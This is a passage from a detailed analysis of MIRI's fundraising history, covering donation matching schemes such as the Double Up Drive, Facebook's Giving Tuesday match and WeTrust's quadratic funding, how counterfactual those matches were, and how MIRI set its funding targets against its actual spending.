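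Instead of offering a match, a charity can announce that a large donor has already given and ask others to add to the gift. Epperson and Reif found three experiments that compared how much donors gave under the two methods, excluding the matching money. In two of them, donors gave slightly more after an announced gift, though the difference could have been due to chance. In the third, they gave 2.4 percent more with a match. In two experiments, the average gift was 24 to 35 percent smaller with a one-to-one match than after an announced gift. If MIRI's large donors were going to give regardless, MIRI could have announced their gifts unconditionally and probably lost little.

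A match may appeal to donors partly because of who offers it. Karlan and List found in *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations* that a match from the Gates Foundation raised more than one from an anonymous donor. Naming the foundation brought in more donors but did not change the average gift, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. Tallinn and Thiel were well known to MIRI's audience, and their support may have reassured people who could not judge the research themselves, though an unconditional gift from either of them could have done the same.

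Researchers know much less about what happens after a match ends. Epperson and Reif found one study in which students gave less after a match ended, cancelling out the earlier gain, and another in which bus passengers continued to offset their carbon emissions more often. This mattered to MIRI because a donor who brought forward future gifts in 2013 might have less to give in 2014. MIRI could hardly have tested this, since Karlan and List needed tens of thousands of letters to measure their effect, and MIRI's two matched drives in 2014 had 116 and 83 donors.

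### What makes a match counterfactual

A donor can make a match counterfactual by promising to waste the money if nobody claims it. Guy Srinivasan, who contributed to a Singularity Institute matching fund in 2011, tried something like this by declaring that he would spend any leftover part of his share on partying. GiveWell replied that this sounded like extortion. It argued that if enough donors refused to respond to such threats, nobody would have a reason to make them, and the money would go to charity unconditionally. GiveWell later offered matches itself, and explained in 2020 that it used a matching donor's giving history, and conversations with the donor, to judge whether the money would otherwise have gone to GiveWell or its recommended charities. Kaufman objected in *GiveWell Donation Matching* that this still rewards funders for threatening to spend their money badly.

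Kaufman had earlier proposed a scale for judging matches. The lowest level is a funder who gives less because of a donor's gift, and the next is one who ignores the gift. Above them are funders who respond to the gift but would otherwise have paid for something about as valuable, and at the top are those who would otherwise have paid for something much less valuable. In *The Counterfactual Validity of Donation Matching*, he advised donors to trust a match only if the funder would match gifts to any charity, as some employers do. None of the matches from MIRI's own large donors would have met that condition.

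The Survival and Flourishing Fund's match in MIRI's December 2025 drive was more counterfactual than the earlier matches. MIRI told donors that it would receive only as much of the $1.6 million grant as they matched by 31 December. Any unclaimed money would go back to Tallinn, who had provided it.

But the fund might have given MIRI much of this money even without a match. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* describes matching pledges as another way of structuring some or all of an ordinary grant. Applicants choose whether to ask for one, and the fund favours those who do because its money then attracts more from other donors. A part-time employee of the fund guessed that MIRI would have received less if it had not asked for a match, "but not a lot less". Gifts that donors had planned before the fund announced the match also counted,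 as long as the money arrived afterward.

Whether a gift brought in matching money also depended on how much other people gave. By the end of 24 December, donors had given MIRI $514,853. More than $1 million of the match was still unclaimed, so someone deciding that day had good reason to think a gift would be doubled. Donors gave another $1,287,584 in the last week, including $582,427 on the final day. MIRI's first count, in January, was only just over $1.6 million, but its later total was about $200,000 more than it needed for the full match. If all of that money was eligible, removing any single gift of less than $200,000 would not have reduced the match.

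What Tallinn would have done with the money if MIRI had not claimed it also mattered to donors who cared about AI risk in general. He had been funding work on AI risk for years, so he would probably have given some of it to similar organisations. That puts the match near the middle of Kaufman's scale, because the gifts brought more money to MIRI, but perhaps at the expense of work that the same donors would have valued about as much.

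## Matching pools run by outsiders, 2017–2019

In 2015, MIRI stopped building its fundraisers around matches from its own donors, but matching returned in 2017. The money now came from professional poker players, from Facebook and PayPal, and from a cryptocurrency start-up, each of which offered it to many charities at once. MIRI did not control these pools and had to compete for a share.

A shared matching pool makes it harder to judge whether a match is counterfactual. When Jaan Tallinn matched gifts to MIRI, a donor only had to ask whether Tallinn would have given MIRI the money anyway. With a shared pool, a gift can bring MIRI extra matching money without increasing the total the pool pays out, because that money would otherwise have gone to another charity on the list.

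### The poker players' matches

In December 2017, professional poker players Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley offered to match gifts to ten charities and funds dollar for dollar, up to $1 million in total. They worked with Raising for Effective Giving (REG), the group that had brought MIRI a smaller match in 2015. According to MIRI's *End-of-the-year matching challenge!* (2017), donors could give through the challenge's website or give directly to MIRI and email the receipt. MIRI was the only recipient concerned with global catastrophes, while the other nine worked on animal welfare, global health and poverty, or criminal justice.

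The players capped MIRI's match at $300,000, and its donors reached the cap within two weeks. MIRI reported that the ten recipients together raised $4.5 million, including matching funds, in under three weeks. Donations just large enough to use up a $1 million match would have brought the total to only $2 million, so either the players added to the pool or donors gave far more than it could match. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to people in poverty, received $588,000 from donors, and the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, received $416,000.

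Donors gave MIRI about $2.2 million of their own money that month, roughly seven times the $300,000 cap on matching. MIRI would very likely have reached the cap without any one of those gifts, even the largest, which was worth $763,970. The players did not match gifts made after MIRI reached the cap.

Smith and other players repeated the match in 2018 as the Double Up Drive. It opened on Giving Tuesday with $940,000 for eight charities working on what the organisers called near-term causes, and a separate $200,000 for MIRI and REG to share. Aaron Merchak, another poker professional, backed the $200,000 pool. As in 2017, MIRI (2018) advised American donors to give to it directly and send in the receipt.

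An anonymous sponsor then added $150,000 to the drive for the near-term charities. A week later Tom Crowley won the DraftKings World Championship, a fantasy sports contest, and donated half the winnings as promised, which added $1.127 million and two more recipients. The pool, by then $2.417 million, ran out 24 hours before the deadline. Martin Crowley matched everything donors gave on the last day, and the matched total passed $2.7 million. MIRI's donors had $229,000 matched, more than the total MIRI and REG were originally going to share.

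It is unclear how much of this money depended on the donors. *Should EAs participate in the Double Up Drive*, an EA Forum post written after the 2018 drive, described three possibilities. The sponsors might give a dollar only when a donor did; they might plan to give a fixed amount regardless, so that donors affected only which charities got it; or they might plan to give, say, $2 million regardless and match donations only above that. The post concluded that the 2018 match seemed to be counterfactual above $2.4 million, the point at which the original pool ran out and Martin Crowley took over, and that outsiders did not know whether the rest was.

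Some evidence suggests that the sponsors would have given most of the rest to charity anyway. Tom Crowley had promised the winnings before the contest was over. Double Up Drive, which is still running, says on its website that it raises its matching funds from sponsors before each drive opens. A gift to MIRI in 2018 therefore probably moved money from one charity to another, except on the last day. Even the gain to MIRI is doubtful, since Merchak had put up money for only two organisations and might have given MIRI much of it without a match.

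### Facebook's race against the clock

On Giving Tuesday in 2018, Facebook and PayPal matched gifts made on Facebook to nearly any registered American charity, dollar for dollar and first come, first served, until they had paid out $7 million. The match opened at 5 a.m. Pacific time. Facebook would match at most $20,000 per donor and $250,000 per charity. It also refused single gifts above $2,500, so a donor who wanted the full $20,000 match had to make eight gifts one after another.

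In 2017, a $2 million matching pool ran out in 86 seconds. A few effective altruists had heard about it less than a week ahead, and donors they recruited gave $379,000, of which Facebook matched only 13 percent. Avi Norowitz's *EA Giving Tuesday Donation Matching Initiative 2018 Retrospective* describes how four volunteers prepared for the next attempt. They started about two months early and spent some 330 hours on it. They set up a Facebook fundraising page for each charity so they could see when each gift arrived, and wrote instructions and recorded videos on how to give as fast as possible. They also bought prepaid debit cards and made about $650 in test donations to find out what Facebook and the banks would allow.

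Some of their advice was wrong. They told donors to call their card companies in advance, but donors who did so reported more payment problems than those who did not. Among Americans planning to give $5,000 or more, 47 percent had such problems. The team had also noticed that the times shown on Facebook's pages lagged by about two seconds, and its videos suggested that people might start a second or two early. The night before, a volunteer, William Kiely, realised that Facebook's receipts showed the true time, so early gifts would not count. The team corrected the advice just in time. Norowitz thought the mistake could have cost up to $100,000 in matching.

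Jeff Kaufman distrusted most donation matches but made an exception for Facebook's. In *Facebook Donation Match* (2018), he reported that he could make eight donations in about eight seconds when practicing, and he planned to split them between two credit cards. He got the full $20,000 matched.

The $7 million pool ran out in about 15 seconds. According to MIRI, 11 donors made 20 gifts to it in that time, worth $40,072, or about $2,000 per gift. MIRI received $61,023 on Facebook that day, so Facebook matched about two thirds of the money. The volunteers' pages for all charities had a similar share matched, $469,000 of $719,000. In 2019 another $7 million pool ran out in 14 seconds, and MIRI had $45,915 of its $77,325 matched.

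MIRI would clearly not have received this money without its donors' efforts. Facebook had no wish to support MIRI in particular, and if MIRI's donors had missed the match, the money would have gone to other charities a second or two later. Norowitz was open about this. He argued that the money would otherwise have reached "organizations of average effectiveness", so moving it did good in proportion to the difference in effectiveness.

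The value of a match depends on how the donor compares MIRI with the charities that would otherwise have received the money. A matched gift of $1,000 brings MIRI another $1,000 and takes $1,000 from average charities. If a donor thinks an average charity does a tenth as much good with a dollar as MIRI does, the match is worth as much to that donor as $900 given to MIRI. If the donor thinks the average charity does half as much good, the match is worth $500. Effective altruists took only about 7 percent of the 2018 pool, so a fast gift to MIRI was unlikely to take matching money from another charity that the donor admired.

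The volunteers turned down two chances of press coverage and kept the words "Giving Tuesday" out of their Facebook group's name, partly because the matching pool was fixed and donors to other charities could have used the same instructions and emptied it faster. Kaufman said that the match distributed money to charities roughly according to how organised their donors were.

The match may also have brought some new giving. Donors who answered a survey reported that, without the match, they would not have given 12 percent of their gifts, about $85,000, in 2018 or 2019. Norowitz called the figure highly uncertain, since it relies on people's guesses about what they would have done. If it is roughly right, the new money from donors was less than a fifth of the $469,000 they redirected.

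### WeTrust and the quadratic rule

The smallest pool, which had the most unusual rule, came from WeTrust Spring, a donation site run by WeTrust, a San Francisco start-up that built financial products on the Ethereum blockchain. In October 2018 WeTrust offered an ordinary match of 100 percent of each person's gifts in ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency, up to $100,000, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Crypto Donation Platform WeTrust Spring Offers Matching Campaign Through Giving Tuesday* (2018). MIRI was not among the 14 charities listed in The Daily Hodl's *Ethereum-Powered Fundraising Platform Launches Groundbreaking Initiative to Spark Social Change With Crypto* (2018).

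By the time MIRI joined, 18 charities were taking part and WeTrust had changed the matching rule. MIRI called the result the first use of "Liberal Radicalism", a method that Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl had proposed that year. Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, also advised WeTrust. The method is now usually called quadratic funding, or quadratic matching when a sponsor pays for it.

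Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, start from the problem that people give too little to things that benefit everyone, because each of them counts only their own share of the benefit. Their remedy is a formula for how much a project should receive. Take the square root of each gift, add the square roots together, and square the sum:

ideal funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

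Here c₁ to cₙ are the individual gifts. The sponsor pays the difference between this figure and what donors gave.

| Gifts | Donors give | Ideal funding | Match before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 0.4 ETH | 0.4 ETH | 0.4 ETH | 0 |
| Two of 0.2 ETH | 0.4 ETH | 0.8 ETH | 0.4 ETH |
| Four of 0.1 ETH | 0.4 ETH | 1.6 ETH | 1.2 ETH |
| One of 10 ETH and one of 0.1 ETH | 10.1 ETH | 12.1 ETH | 2 ETH |

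The square root of each of the four 0.1 ETH gifts is about 0.316. These add up to about 1.265, and the square of that sum is 1.6. A single gift gets no match because squaring its square root returns the original amount.

The formula offsets the incentive to leave giving to others. If four people have given equal amounts and one of them adds a cent, the project's funding rises by four cents. A person who gets a quarter of the benefit therefore pays a quarter of the cost, and has reason to give as much as would be best for the group. Buterin and colleagues prove that the result is optimal when people act independently, care only about their own benefit from a project, and ignore the cost of the match.

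MIRI's donors did not fit that proof well. Someone who gives to reduce a danger to all of humanity already considers other people's benefit, at least in part, so the formula may correct for selfishness that is not there. The method also assumes an unlimited budget. *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (2022) points out that the money needed grows with the square of participation, while sponsors' funds are limited. In practice, the sponsor scales every match down by the same factor, so if the ideal matches total ten times the pool, each charity gets a tenth of its ideal match.

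MIRI received 64 qualifying gifts totalling 147.751 ETH. If the gifts had all been equal, the ideal match would have been about 9,300 ETH. If 63 had been at the minimum of 0.1 ETH and one donor had given the rest, it would have been about 860 ETH. A speaker in a transcript published by PDIS, a digital innovation office in Taiwan's government, put the whole pool at "$100,000 or 500 ETH", so WeTrust would have had to scale the match down in either case.

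WeTrust's exact version puzzled MIRI's supporters, some of whom worked hard to understand how large gifts could give a minimum gift of 0.1 ETH a match of 450 percent. The last row of the table shows the likely reason. Alongside a gift of 10 ETH, a gift of 0.1 ETH draws a match of 2 ETH, twenty times its own size, before scaling. The more a charity has already received, the more a small gift adds to its ideal match, which would explain why large gifts to MIRI increased the match on small ones so much.

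Sponsors have used different versions of the formula. Gitcoin, a site for funding open-source software, ran its own match a few months after WeTrust's. Gitcoin's *Experiments With Liberal Radicalism* (2022) gives an example in which one gift of $275 draws a match of $275, and ten gifts of $27.50 draw $2,750. Gitcoin was treating the full ideal funding as the match, without first subtracting what donors gave, so a lone donor gets a one-to-one match instead of nothing.

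MIRI received more than 91 percent of WeTrust's matching money. The Lupus Foundation came second, with 22 gifts totalling 23.851 ETH. The formula explains only a little of MIRI's lead, because MIRI's donors had also given six times as much ether as the Lupus Foundation's. If WeTrust had divided the pool in proportion to the sums given, MIRI could have received up to 86 percent.

MIRI received ether worth a little over $31,000 from the WeTrust campaign, including both donations and matching funds. Even if all of that had been matching funds, WeTrust would have paid out only about $34,000 across the 18 charities, about a third of the $100,000 it had advertised. A fall in the price of ether could explain part of the gap if WeTrust had fixed the pool in ether. WeTrust may also have limited the total match to the total that donors gave, as in its original offer.

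Whether the money was counterfactual depends partly on which of these happened. If WeTrust was always going to pay out a fixed sum, MIRI's gain was a loss for the Lupus Foundation and the other charities. If the payout grew with donations, MIRI's donors led WeTrust to give away some money it might otherwise have kept. For MIRI, the match was almost certainly extra money, since WeTrust had launched the campaign without MIRI.

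### Collusion and split identities

A matching rule that pays more for many small gifts gives people a reason to pose as many small donors. Someone with 0.4 ETH could split it equally among four Ethereum accounts and draw a match of 1.2 ETH before scaling, while a single gift would draw none. In an example from Buterin and colleagues, a sponsor pays only a tenth of the ideal amount, yet a person who gives under 20 false names to a project they secretly own still gets back at least twice what they put in. Buterin and colleagues conclude that the method cannot work without a reliable way of checking identities.

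Collusion between real people is harder to prevent. In the paper's example, 100 people each give $1,000 to a sham project and split the proceeds. Under the same scaling, the project receives $1 million and each member profits by $9,000. But a member who secretly gives nothing saves $1,000 and loses only $199 of the payout, so members have a strong reason to cheat one another and the scheme tends to fail.

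MIRI's supporters had no such reason to cheat. They were not splitting any proceeds, and each wanted MIRI to have the money. They also knew one another through LessWrong and similar forums, where they could discuss the multiplier. One donor later recalled adding about $80 because someone at MIRI had advised that a gift of about that size, but not one much larger or smaller, would draw an unusually good match. Nobody broke a rule or pretended to be someone else, but economists would still call this collusion, because the donors coordinated and the proof assumes they do not. When donors coordinate, the match measures how well a charity's supporters are organised as well as how many people value its work.

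Gitcoin ran into the same difficulty in February 2019. It had $25,000 to share among about 25 software projects and checked identity by the age of people's GitHub accounts. One project received a match of $1,702 on $368 from ten people. When Gitcoin extended the deadline by two days, the results swung heavily towards a single project. Gitcoin's *Radical Results* (2022) attributes this to collusion, "likely unintentionally", and reports that Gitcoin decided on its own to discard the last two days.

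Later organisers have tried to remove suspicious gifts from the match without punishing the charity. The Tor Project's *Funding distribution* describes a quadratic round in which software flags linked accounts and bursts of tiny gifts, and a small committee reviews them. Flagged gifts still go to the project but do not count towards its match. This would catch a donor who split one gift between several accounts, but not 64 real people who had all read the same advice.

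### Employer matching and the 2018 total

Employer matching brought in more than $62,000 during the 2018 fundraiser, in addition to what it had brought in earlier that year. In December 2017, donors who used employer matching gave a total of more than $100,000.

Employer matches have the strongest case for being counterfactual for MIRI, because they come closest to passing Kaufman's test of being open to any charity. Whether they increase total charitable giving depends on the employee. One of the quadratic rule's three authors worked for an employer that matched up to $15,000 a year. If an employee there would otherwise have given nothing, the match is new money from the company, but if they would have used the full $15,000 on other charities, giving to MIRI only redirects it.

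MIRI estimated that all matching made up about 37 percent of the 2018 total, or roughly $352,000. It did not separate WeTrust's match from the gifts that came with it, but subtracting the other three matching sources from $352,000 leaves about $21,000 for the match.

| Source | Matching money for MIRI, 2018 drive |
|---|---|
| Double Up Drive | $229,000 |
| Employers | Over $62,000 |
| Facebook and PayPal | $40,072 |
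| WeTrust | About $21,000 (estimate) |

About two thirds of the money therefore came from the Double Up Drive, whose sponsors were most likely to have given anyway. The matches from Facebook and employers, which MIRI would almost certainly not have received otherwise, totaled about $102,000, or 11 percent of what the fundraiser raised.

MIRI was more generous in what it counted as counterfactual. In its review of the 2019 drive, it wrote that it had taken part in only one "counterfactual" matching opportunity that year, compared with three in 2018, and suggested that this may have put off supporters who cared about leverage. The three must have included the Double Up Drive, since employer matching was available in both years. Without the Double Up Drive and WeTrust, MIRI had about $250,000 less in matching money to offer its donors in 2019, regardless of what the sponsors would otherwise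 have done with that money.

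## How MIRI calculated its funding targets

MIRI usually based its fundraising goals on large donors' matches until it dropped the matches in the summer of 2015. From then on, it based its goals on its own plans, mainly how fast it wanted to hire and how long a runway it wanted to keep.

### Five targets in the summer of 2015

MIRI opened the summer 2015 drive with five targets and described what it would do at each.

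| Target | MIRI's name for it | What the money would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | Continued growth | One to three more researchers, for a team of six to eight |
| $500,000 | Accelerated growth | A team of about ten, one or two type theorists, a programme for visiting scholars |
| $1.5 million | Taking MIRI to the next level | A "research steward" to recruit top mathematicians around the world, and better job offers |
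| $3 million | Bolstering our fundamentals | Specialised conferences and retreats, programming tournaments, better equipment, a longer runway |
| $6 million | A new MIRI | New research teams taking different approaches to alignment |

Type theory is a field between mathematics and computer science. MIRI wanted specialists in it to build tools for studying programs that reason about similar programs.

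MIRI told donors that the list would let them "collectively decide how quickly we develop as an organization". According to *Targets 1 and 2* (2015), MIRI already had enough money to grow from three researchers to five, so donors were deciding about growth beyond that.

MIRI planned to keep twelve months of runway as it grew, so for each new researcher it had to add a year's salary to its reserves as well as pay the salary itself. If the first $250,000 had all gone into reserves, it would have been enough for three researchers at about $83,000 each, and their actual salaries would have had to come from later donations.

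Some donors liked the format. One wrote in a comment on Soares's appeal that having several targets helped "bring clarity to thinking about the effect of my possible donations". Another said on MIRI's LessWrong thread that they had given $540 to help reach the type theory goal. But the larger targets were less definite. When Wei Dai, a regular commenter on the site, asked what the new team at the $6 million target would work on, Soares replied that MIRI had several candidates and had not settled on one.

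Donors passed the $250,000 target with four weeks to go and the $500,000 target before the last week. MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) reported another $129,123 toward the $1.5 million target. In it, MIRI credited the fundraiser and a series of summer workshops with two new hires, Mihály Bárász and Scott Garrabrant. MIRI's *Final fundraiser day announcing our new team* (2015) reported that MIRI had also brought in an intern to begin the type theory project. Bárász later put off joining until 2016.

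MIRI had six researchers at the end of 2015 and seven in March 2017. It still listed the team of ten as an outstanding goal, and it expected to leave the type theorist's job unfilled for at least another six months. So about a year and a half after donors reached the $500,000 target, MIRI had a team of the size it had promised for $250,000. This was partly because MIRI chose to slow hiring in 2016 to settle in the new researchers and write up results.

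### The winter 2015 targets

The winter drive had four targets. At $150,000, MIRI could maintain its runway in early 2016 and continue its current work. At $450,000, it could do more academic outreach and would be much more confident that it could sustain its growth. At $1 million, it would recruit more heavily and take on new projects. The $6 million target was again for "a new MIRI".

MIRI had increased its planned spending after the summer fundraiser's success, so the lowest target was now the amount it needed to sustain the new budget. In the summer, the lowest target had included money to hire new researchers.

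| Planned spending over the next twelve months | Amount |
|---|---|
| Existing research staff and contractors | $700,000 |
| New research staff | $150,000 |
| Administrators | $475,000 |
| Office rent and other business costs | $250,000 |
| Workshops, retreats and other research events | $250,000 |
| Total | $1,825,000 |

A grant from the Future of Life Institute covered about $100,000 of the new budget, and the rest depended on donors and future grants. Once the drive passed $150,000, MIRI said in the comments that further gifts would let it move significantly faster to hire several researchers it was considering. It is harder for a donor to check whether a gift sped up hiring than whether MIRI hired a type theorist.

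### 2016: keeping a year's runway

For its only fundraiser of 2016, MIRI set targets of $750,000, $1 million and $1.25 million. It expected to spend $2 million to $2.2 million in 2017, and at that rate it had about 14 months of runway. It expected the fundraiser to bring in four fifths of the next year's donations, so raising $750,000 would mean total donations of $937,500 for that year.

These inputs are enough to estimate how each target would have changed the runway. With a budget of $2.1 million, the middle of the range, 14 months of runway is $2.45 million in reserves. MIRI thought Open Philanthropy would probably renew its $500,000 grant and expected a final $80,000 from the Future of Life Institute. Each estimate in the table is the reserves plus donations and grants, minus a year's spending.

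| Raised in the drive | All donations over the year | Reserves a year later | Runway a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| $750,000 | $937,500 | $1.87 million | 10.7 months |
| $1 million | $1.25 million | $2.18 million | 12.5 months |
| $1.25 million | $1.56 million | $2.49 million | 14.2 months |

The results fit MIRI's descriptions well. MIRI said that at $750,000 it would carry out its plans, but more cautiously. At $1 million it might still fall below a year's runway if it hired more people than expected, and at $1.25 million it saw no real risk of that. It did not expect donations beyond $1.25 million to affect its 2017 plans much.

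Donors gave about $160,000 less than the lowest target. On the same assumptions, this would have left MIRI with 9.5 months of runway instead of 10.7. MIRI's *November 2016 Newsletter* (2016) nonetheless told supporters that MIRI had to make up the difference "if we're going to move forward on our 2017 plans". MIRI could not afford three-month trials for all of its candidates.

In its update after the drive, MIRI estimated that for every additional $75,000 a year it could expect, it would probably try out one more researcher over the next 18 months, up to a maximum of three to five trials. Each $75,000 a year comes to $112,500 over 18 months, far more than a three-month trial would cost, so most of the money was presumably for paying researchers who stayed. Because the estimate depended on expected yearly income, a one-time gift of $1,000 did less for hiring than a $1,000 gift that seemed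 likely to be repeated.

### 2017: 18 months and a third of the money

By December 2017 MIRI wanted to hire about ten research staff within two years, mostly software engineers. MIRI (2017) forecast spending of $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019, and decided that an organisation of its new size needed a runway of 18 months instead of 12.

The 2017 targets were $625,000, $850,000 and $1.25 million. Each was about a third of what MIRI thought it needed by the start of 2019 from donors other than Open Philanthropy. MIRI used a third because it assumed that the 2017 drive, the 2018 drive and all the donations between them would raise roughly equal amounts.

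MIRI did not set out the full calculation behind its $850,000 target, but the figure is easy to approximate. Its reserves and Open Philanthropy's next payment would leave about nine months of runway at the start of 2019, which was nine months short of 18. At $3.5 million a year, nine months cost $2.625 million, and a third of that is $875,000.

Readers can interpret the other targets the same way, by working out what budget the money would support with 18 months of runway.

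| Target | Implied donations by the start of 2019 | Yearly spending they would support |
|---|---|---|
| $625,000 | $1.875 million | $3.0 million |
| $850,000 | $2.55 million | $3.45 million |
| $1.25 million | $3.75 million | $4.25 million |

These are estimates, and the last is probably too high, since faster hiring would have used up more of the reserves during 2018. They are consistent with what MIRI told donors, which was that with $625,000 it could grow in 2018 but would probably have to slow or stop that growth in 2019, with $850,000 it could carry out the two-year plan, and with $1.25 million it could hire faster or pay more.

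Roughly two thirds of the $850,000 target came from MIRI's decision to be more cautious about its reserves. With the twelve-month runway it had aimed for until then, MIRI would have been only three months short, and the same calculation would have given a target of about $290,000 instead of $875,000.

That December's drive alone raised nearly all of the $2.55 million MIRI had hoped to collect in 13 months. Over those 13 months, MIRI received about $6.2 million from sources other than Open Philanthropy, more than twice what it had hoped for. The drive supplied about 40 percent of that money, fairly close to the third MIRI had assumed.

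### 2018: next year's budget minus this year's income

The 2018 targets were the simplest. MIRI (2018) aimed to "make enough each year to pay for the next year", so it subtracted the money it had raised from 1 January to 25 November from its expected spending in 2019.

| Forecast for 2019 | Expected spending | Already raised in 2018 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $4.4 million | $4.3 million | $100,000 |
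| Most likely | $4.8 million | $4.3 million | $500,000 |
| High | $5.5 million | $4.3 million | $1.2 million |

MIRI used the last two differences as its targets. It mentioned the $100,000 only in a footnote, and explained that such a low target would have been misleading when its budget might be as high as $5.5 million.

A growing charity that follows this rule adds to its reserves every year, because it raises enough for next year's larger budget while spending this year's smaller one. MIRI expected to spend $3.5 million in 2018, so raising $4.8 million would have added $1.3 million to its reserves. Those reserves already covered about 18 months, so MIRI could have paid its staff through 2019 without the $500,000 target, which was the amount needed to keep its income growing with its budget.

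Subtracting one large number from another also made the target very sensitive to small errors. If the $4.8 million spending forecast was 10 percent too high, MIRI needed almost nothing from the drive, and if it was 10 percent too low, MIRI needed almost twice as much. MIRI spent about $6 million in 2019. Using that figure, the target would have been $1.7 million, well above the $951,817 that the drive raised.

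### 2019: one target and more than a year of reserves

In 2019 MIRI set a single target of $1 million. It expected to spend $6.8 million in 2020 and wanted to start that year with enough cash for 1.25 to 1.5 years (MIRI 2019), which is $8.5 million to $10.2 million on that budget. Subtracting the $1 million target leaves $7.5 million to $9.2 million that MIRI already had or was counting on.

The range probably reflects MIRI's uncertainty about its spending, which it estimated at $6.4 million to $7.4 million. A reserve of about $9.4 million would last 1.47 years at the lower rate and 1.27 years at the higher one. Because donors gave $399,000 less than MIRI asked for, the reserve would have been about $9 million, enough for 1.2 to 1.4 years. MIRI later gave the same range for its reserve at the start of 2020.

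Missing the target by 40 percent therefore shortened MIRI's runway by about three weeks. The full $1 million would have covered less than eight weeks of expenses. MIRI's hiring and salaries affected its runway more than whether the fundraiser met its target.

A donor on the EA Forum asked whether MIRI knew of any large upcoming grants that it had not factored into the target. MIRI replied that it had included every grant it was sure or very likely to receive and had left out the uncertain ones. A few months later, it received its $7.7 million grant from Open Philanthropy.

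### Forecasts and outcomes

| Year | MIRI's forecast | Date of forecast | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1.825 million | December 2015 | $1.73 million |
| 2017 | $2 million to $2.2 million | September 2016 | $2.1 million |
| 2018 | $2.8 million | December 2017 | Just over $3.75 million |
| 2019 | $3.5 million | December 2017 | About $6 million |
| 2019 | $4.8 million | November 2018 | About $6 million |
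| 2020 | $6.8 million | December 2019 | $7.7 million |

MIRI's spending forecasts were close until the record fundraiser of 2017 and too low afterward. In late 2018, MIRI expected to spend $3.5 million that year, but its *2018 in review* (2019) put the final figure at just over $3.75 million, 34 percent above MIRI's original forecast for the year. Spending in 2019 was about 70 percent above the forecast MIRI had made two years earlier. It was also above the top of the range MIRI had published a year earlier, though that range left out the cost of moving to new offices. The $7.7 million figure for 2020 comes from a later account by MIRI (2024) and is slightly higher than MIRI's estimate in late 2020.

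Hiring went closer to plan. In October 2016, MIRI (2016) hoped to double its research team of seven over the next year or two. Turnover slowed this, and the team had about 11 people at the end of 2017, judging by MIRI's later figures. MIRI then set its goal of adding about ten more by the end of 2019. It had added only two by November 2018, and the following May it thought six to eight most likely. By December 2019 it had added eight, including one on a six-month trial. A ninth was due to join in February, which would bring the team to 20.

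In its 2018 appeal, MIRI told donors that nearly all the uncertainty in its budget came from how many people it would hire. But it hired slightly fewer researchers than planned and still spent far more, so it must have spent more on each of them or on other things. In 2016 it had estimated that a team of 13 to 17 researchers would cost $3 million to $4 million a year, or about $230,000 per researcher, including administration and rent. By 2020 the cost per researcher was over $300,000.

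One likely cause, which MIRI noted in its 2018 appeal, is that its model did not account for a tendency to spend more when fundraising went well. The targets were therefore partly circular, because MIRI based them on estimates of its spending, which depended on how much donors gave.

### What MIRI did with the surplus from 2017

The money raised in 2017 let MIRI move ahead with its plans "with confidence", according to its *2017 in review* (2018). In 2018, MIRI spent roughly $950,000 more than it had forecast.

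MIRI spent about $300,000 of this on a new office in Berkeley. It had few suitable places to choose from, and the best one needed a tenant from November 2018, although MIRI could not move in until January. It took the office anyway and paid to divide up the open layout. MIRI thought it would almost certainly have ended up somewhere much worse on its original budget.

MIRI spent about another $170,000 on nine research interns, who each stayed about two and a half months. It offered them higher wages than before because engineers had other good options. By the following May it had made formal offers to two of them. Another $54,000 went to people retraining for alignment work, although Open Philanthropy had given MIRI a separate grant for that purpose.

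That leaves a little over $400,000. Much of it paid for AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a workshop series for programmers who might want to work on alignment. MIRI covered participants' expenses and held eight workshops in 2018. One participant from that year joined its staff, four became interns, and about ten others had good prospects of joining within a year. MIRI also spent more than expected on visas, gave raises to staff who had accepted salaries well below market rates, and found it easier to hire senior people such as Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer.

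MIRI concluded that it could turn unexpected money into "very high-value actions", though it did not promise to do so again. It published no estimate of how much the office or the higher salaries had helped the research. MIRI raised just over $5.1 million in 2018, about $1.35 million more than it spent. Civic Intelligence, a site that summarises tax returns, lists a larger increase in net assets, of $2.05 million. The return includes more contributions than MIRI's own total, and MIRI's accountants treated the renovation as an asset instead of an expense.

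### What one more dollar would do

Small donors would have had as much reason to give even if a donation had mattered only when it carried MIRI past its next target, as the 2015 targets could suggest. Suppose the total was equally likely to end up anywhere between $250,000 and $500,000. A $1,000 gift would then have a 1 in 250 chance of taking MIRI past $500,000, so its expected value would be 1/250 of the value of reaching that target.

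In practice MIRI changed its plans gradually. An extra gift went into the same reserves as its other money and made MIRI slightly more willing to hire. On the 2020 budget, $1,000 paid for about an hour and a quarter of MIRI's work. In 2017 MIRI said the amount of extra money it could use was roughly proportional to the number of researchers it could add, and it did not expect to run out of important work for them. A year earlier, it had planned to stop growing at 13 to 17 researchers.

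The targets were a poor guide to how much MIRI depended on each fundraiser, because its forecasts left out large surprise gifts. MIRI explained in 2017 that it would be unwise to rely on them. That was sensible for planning salaries, but such gifts kept arriving. MIRI had expected another $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, which instead increased its grant and said it had done so "sooner than expected". An anonymous investor gave $1.02 million in 2018. MIRI must have received that gift before it set the year's targets, because it raised less than $1 million after 25 November. Without the gift, the $500,000 target would have been about $1.5 million.

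The 2017 targets look more reasonable without the largest gifts. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) reported that 117 donors who gave between $500 and $50,000 contributed a total of about $745,000 in December 2017. Those gifts alone would have met MIRI's $625,000 target, but not its $850,000 target.

MIRI also went ahead with most of its plans when it missed a target. The 2018 target of $1.2 million was meant to let income keep up with spending of $5.5 million. The drive fell about $250,000 short, and MIRI spent about $6 million. It missed its only target in 2019 and increased its spending again. In 2016 it might have slowed its hiring if donors had not made up the difference by late December.

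MIRI sometimes told donors that their money mattered less than usual. In the 2017 appeal, it suggested that long-time supporters might consider funding other projects that year because MIRI had a longer runway. It added that it knew of no better use for additional money than MIRI.

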